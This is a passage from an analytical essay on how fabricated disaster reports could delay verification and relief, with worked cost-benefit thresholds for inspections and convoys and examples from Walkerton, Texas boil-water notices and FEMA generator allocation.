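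Most evidence on simultaneous crises is about relief. Competing news made the United States less likely to help after a disaster, and two earlier hurricanes had used up equipment that Puerto Rico needed. Neither finding shows that inspectors were too busy to check a true report, though dozens of alarms in one night would probably have that effect.

None of the events in the table involved a flood of fabricated reports, so the claim that noise would lengthen such delays is an inference. It is strongest where several conditions occur together, as in a remote district with contaminated water, no phone service and few residents with relatives in the capital. People there have almost no evidence that could outweigh a false assurance.

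### Acting before certainty

The best reply to the timing test is that officials can act before they are certain. They can send someone to look, as Network Rail did at Carlisle Bridge. Suppose an inspection costs £1,000, a relief convoy costs £100,000, and arriving in time prevents £10 million of harm. The inspection is worthwhile if the chance that the report is true exceeds 1 in 10,000, and the convoy if it exceeds 1 in 100. If the inspector can reach the town in six hours, noise can delay verification by only about six hours, however many posts there are.

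Health officials already work this way with water. Those in Walkerton issued their warning two days before their own test results came back. In Texas, by the Wednesday, 276 of the 332 affected water systems had told customers to boil their water. Low pressure can let contamination into the pipes, so a supplier can issue such a notice without waiting for laboratory results. If the water turns out to be clean, families have wasted some fuel and time. Boiling can do harm if the contaminant is lead, because it concentrates the lead.

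Slow relief can also start before verification is complete. In the food shortage, donors could load a ship on day 45, after the first warning, and keep checking while it was at sea. The food would arrive on day 192, 12 days late instead of 57. Noise would no longer delay it unless donors were still undecided when the ship reached port. If the warning proved false, they could send the cargo elsewhere or sell it, at a loss. Unloading it in a district with a good harvest would push down prices and hurt the farmers there.

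Inspection becomes impractical when false alarms arrive faster than inspectors can check them. If ten teams can each visit two towns a day, and fabricated reports name 50 new towns a day, the backlog grows by 30 towns a day. After four days, 120 towns are waiting, and a town added to the list then must wait six days. Phone calls and internet probes could rule out most false reports of blackouts before a team travels. They can't show whether water is contaminated, so large numbers of false alarms about contamination would be harder to clear.

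Supplies run out before inspections are finished. FEMA's plan is to support essential services first in areas expected to regain power within two weeks, and to send emergency supplies selectively to places facing the longest outages. Its planners call the expected duration of the outage the most critical information. A forged repair estimate that shortened the expected outage from three weeks to five days could therefore lead FEMA to send generators to the wrong place, even if everyone agreed which towns had no power.

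When only one generator is left, sending it on a false report means a hospital that needs it goes without. Suppose ten hospitals appear to have asked for it, each claiming to have 12 hours of fuel, and delivery takes four hours. The dispatcher can spend up to eight hours checking the requests without making the delivery late. After that, more checking could leave the hospital that needs the generator without power, so she does better to send it to the one whose request is most likely to be real.
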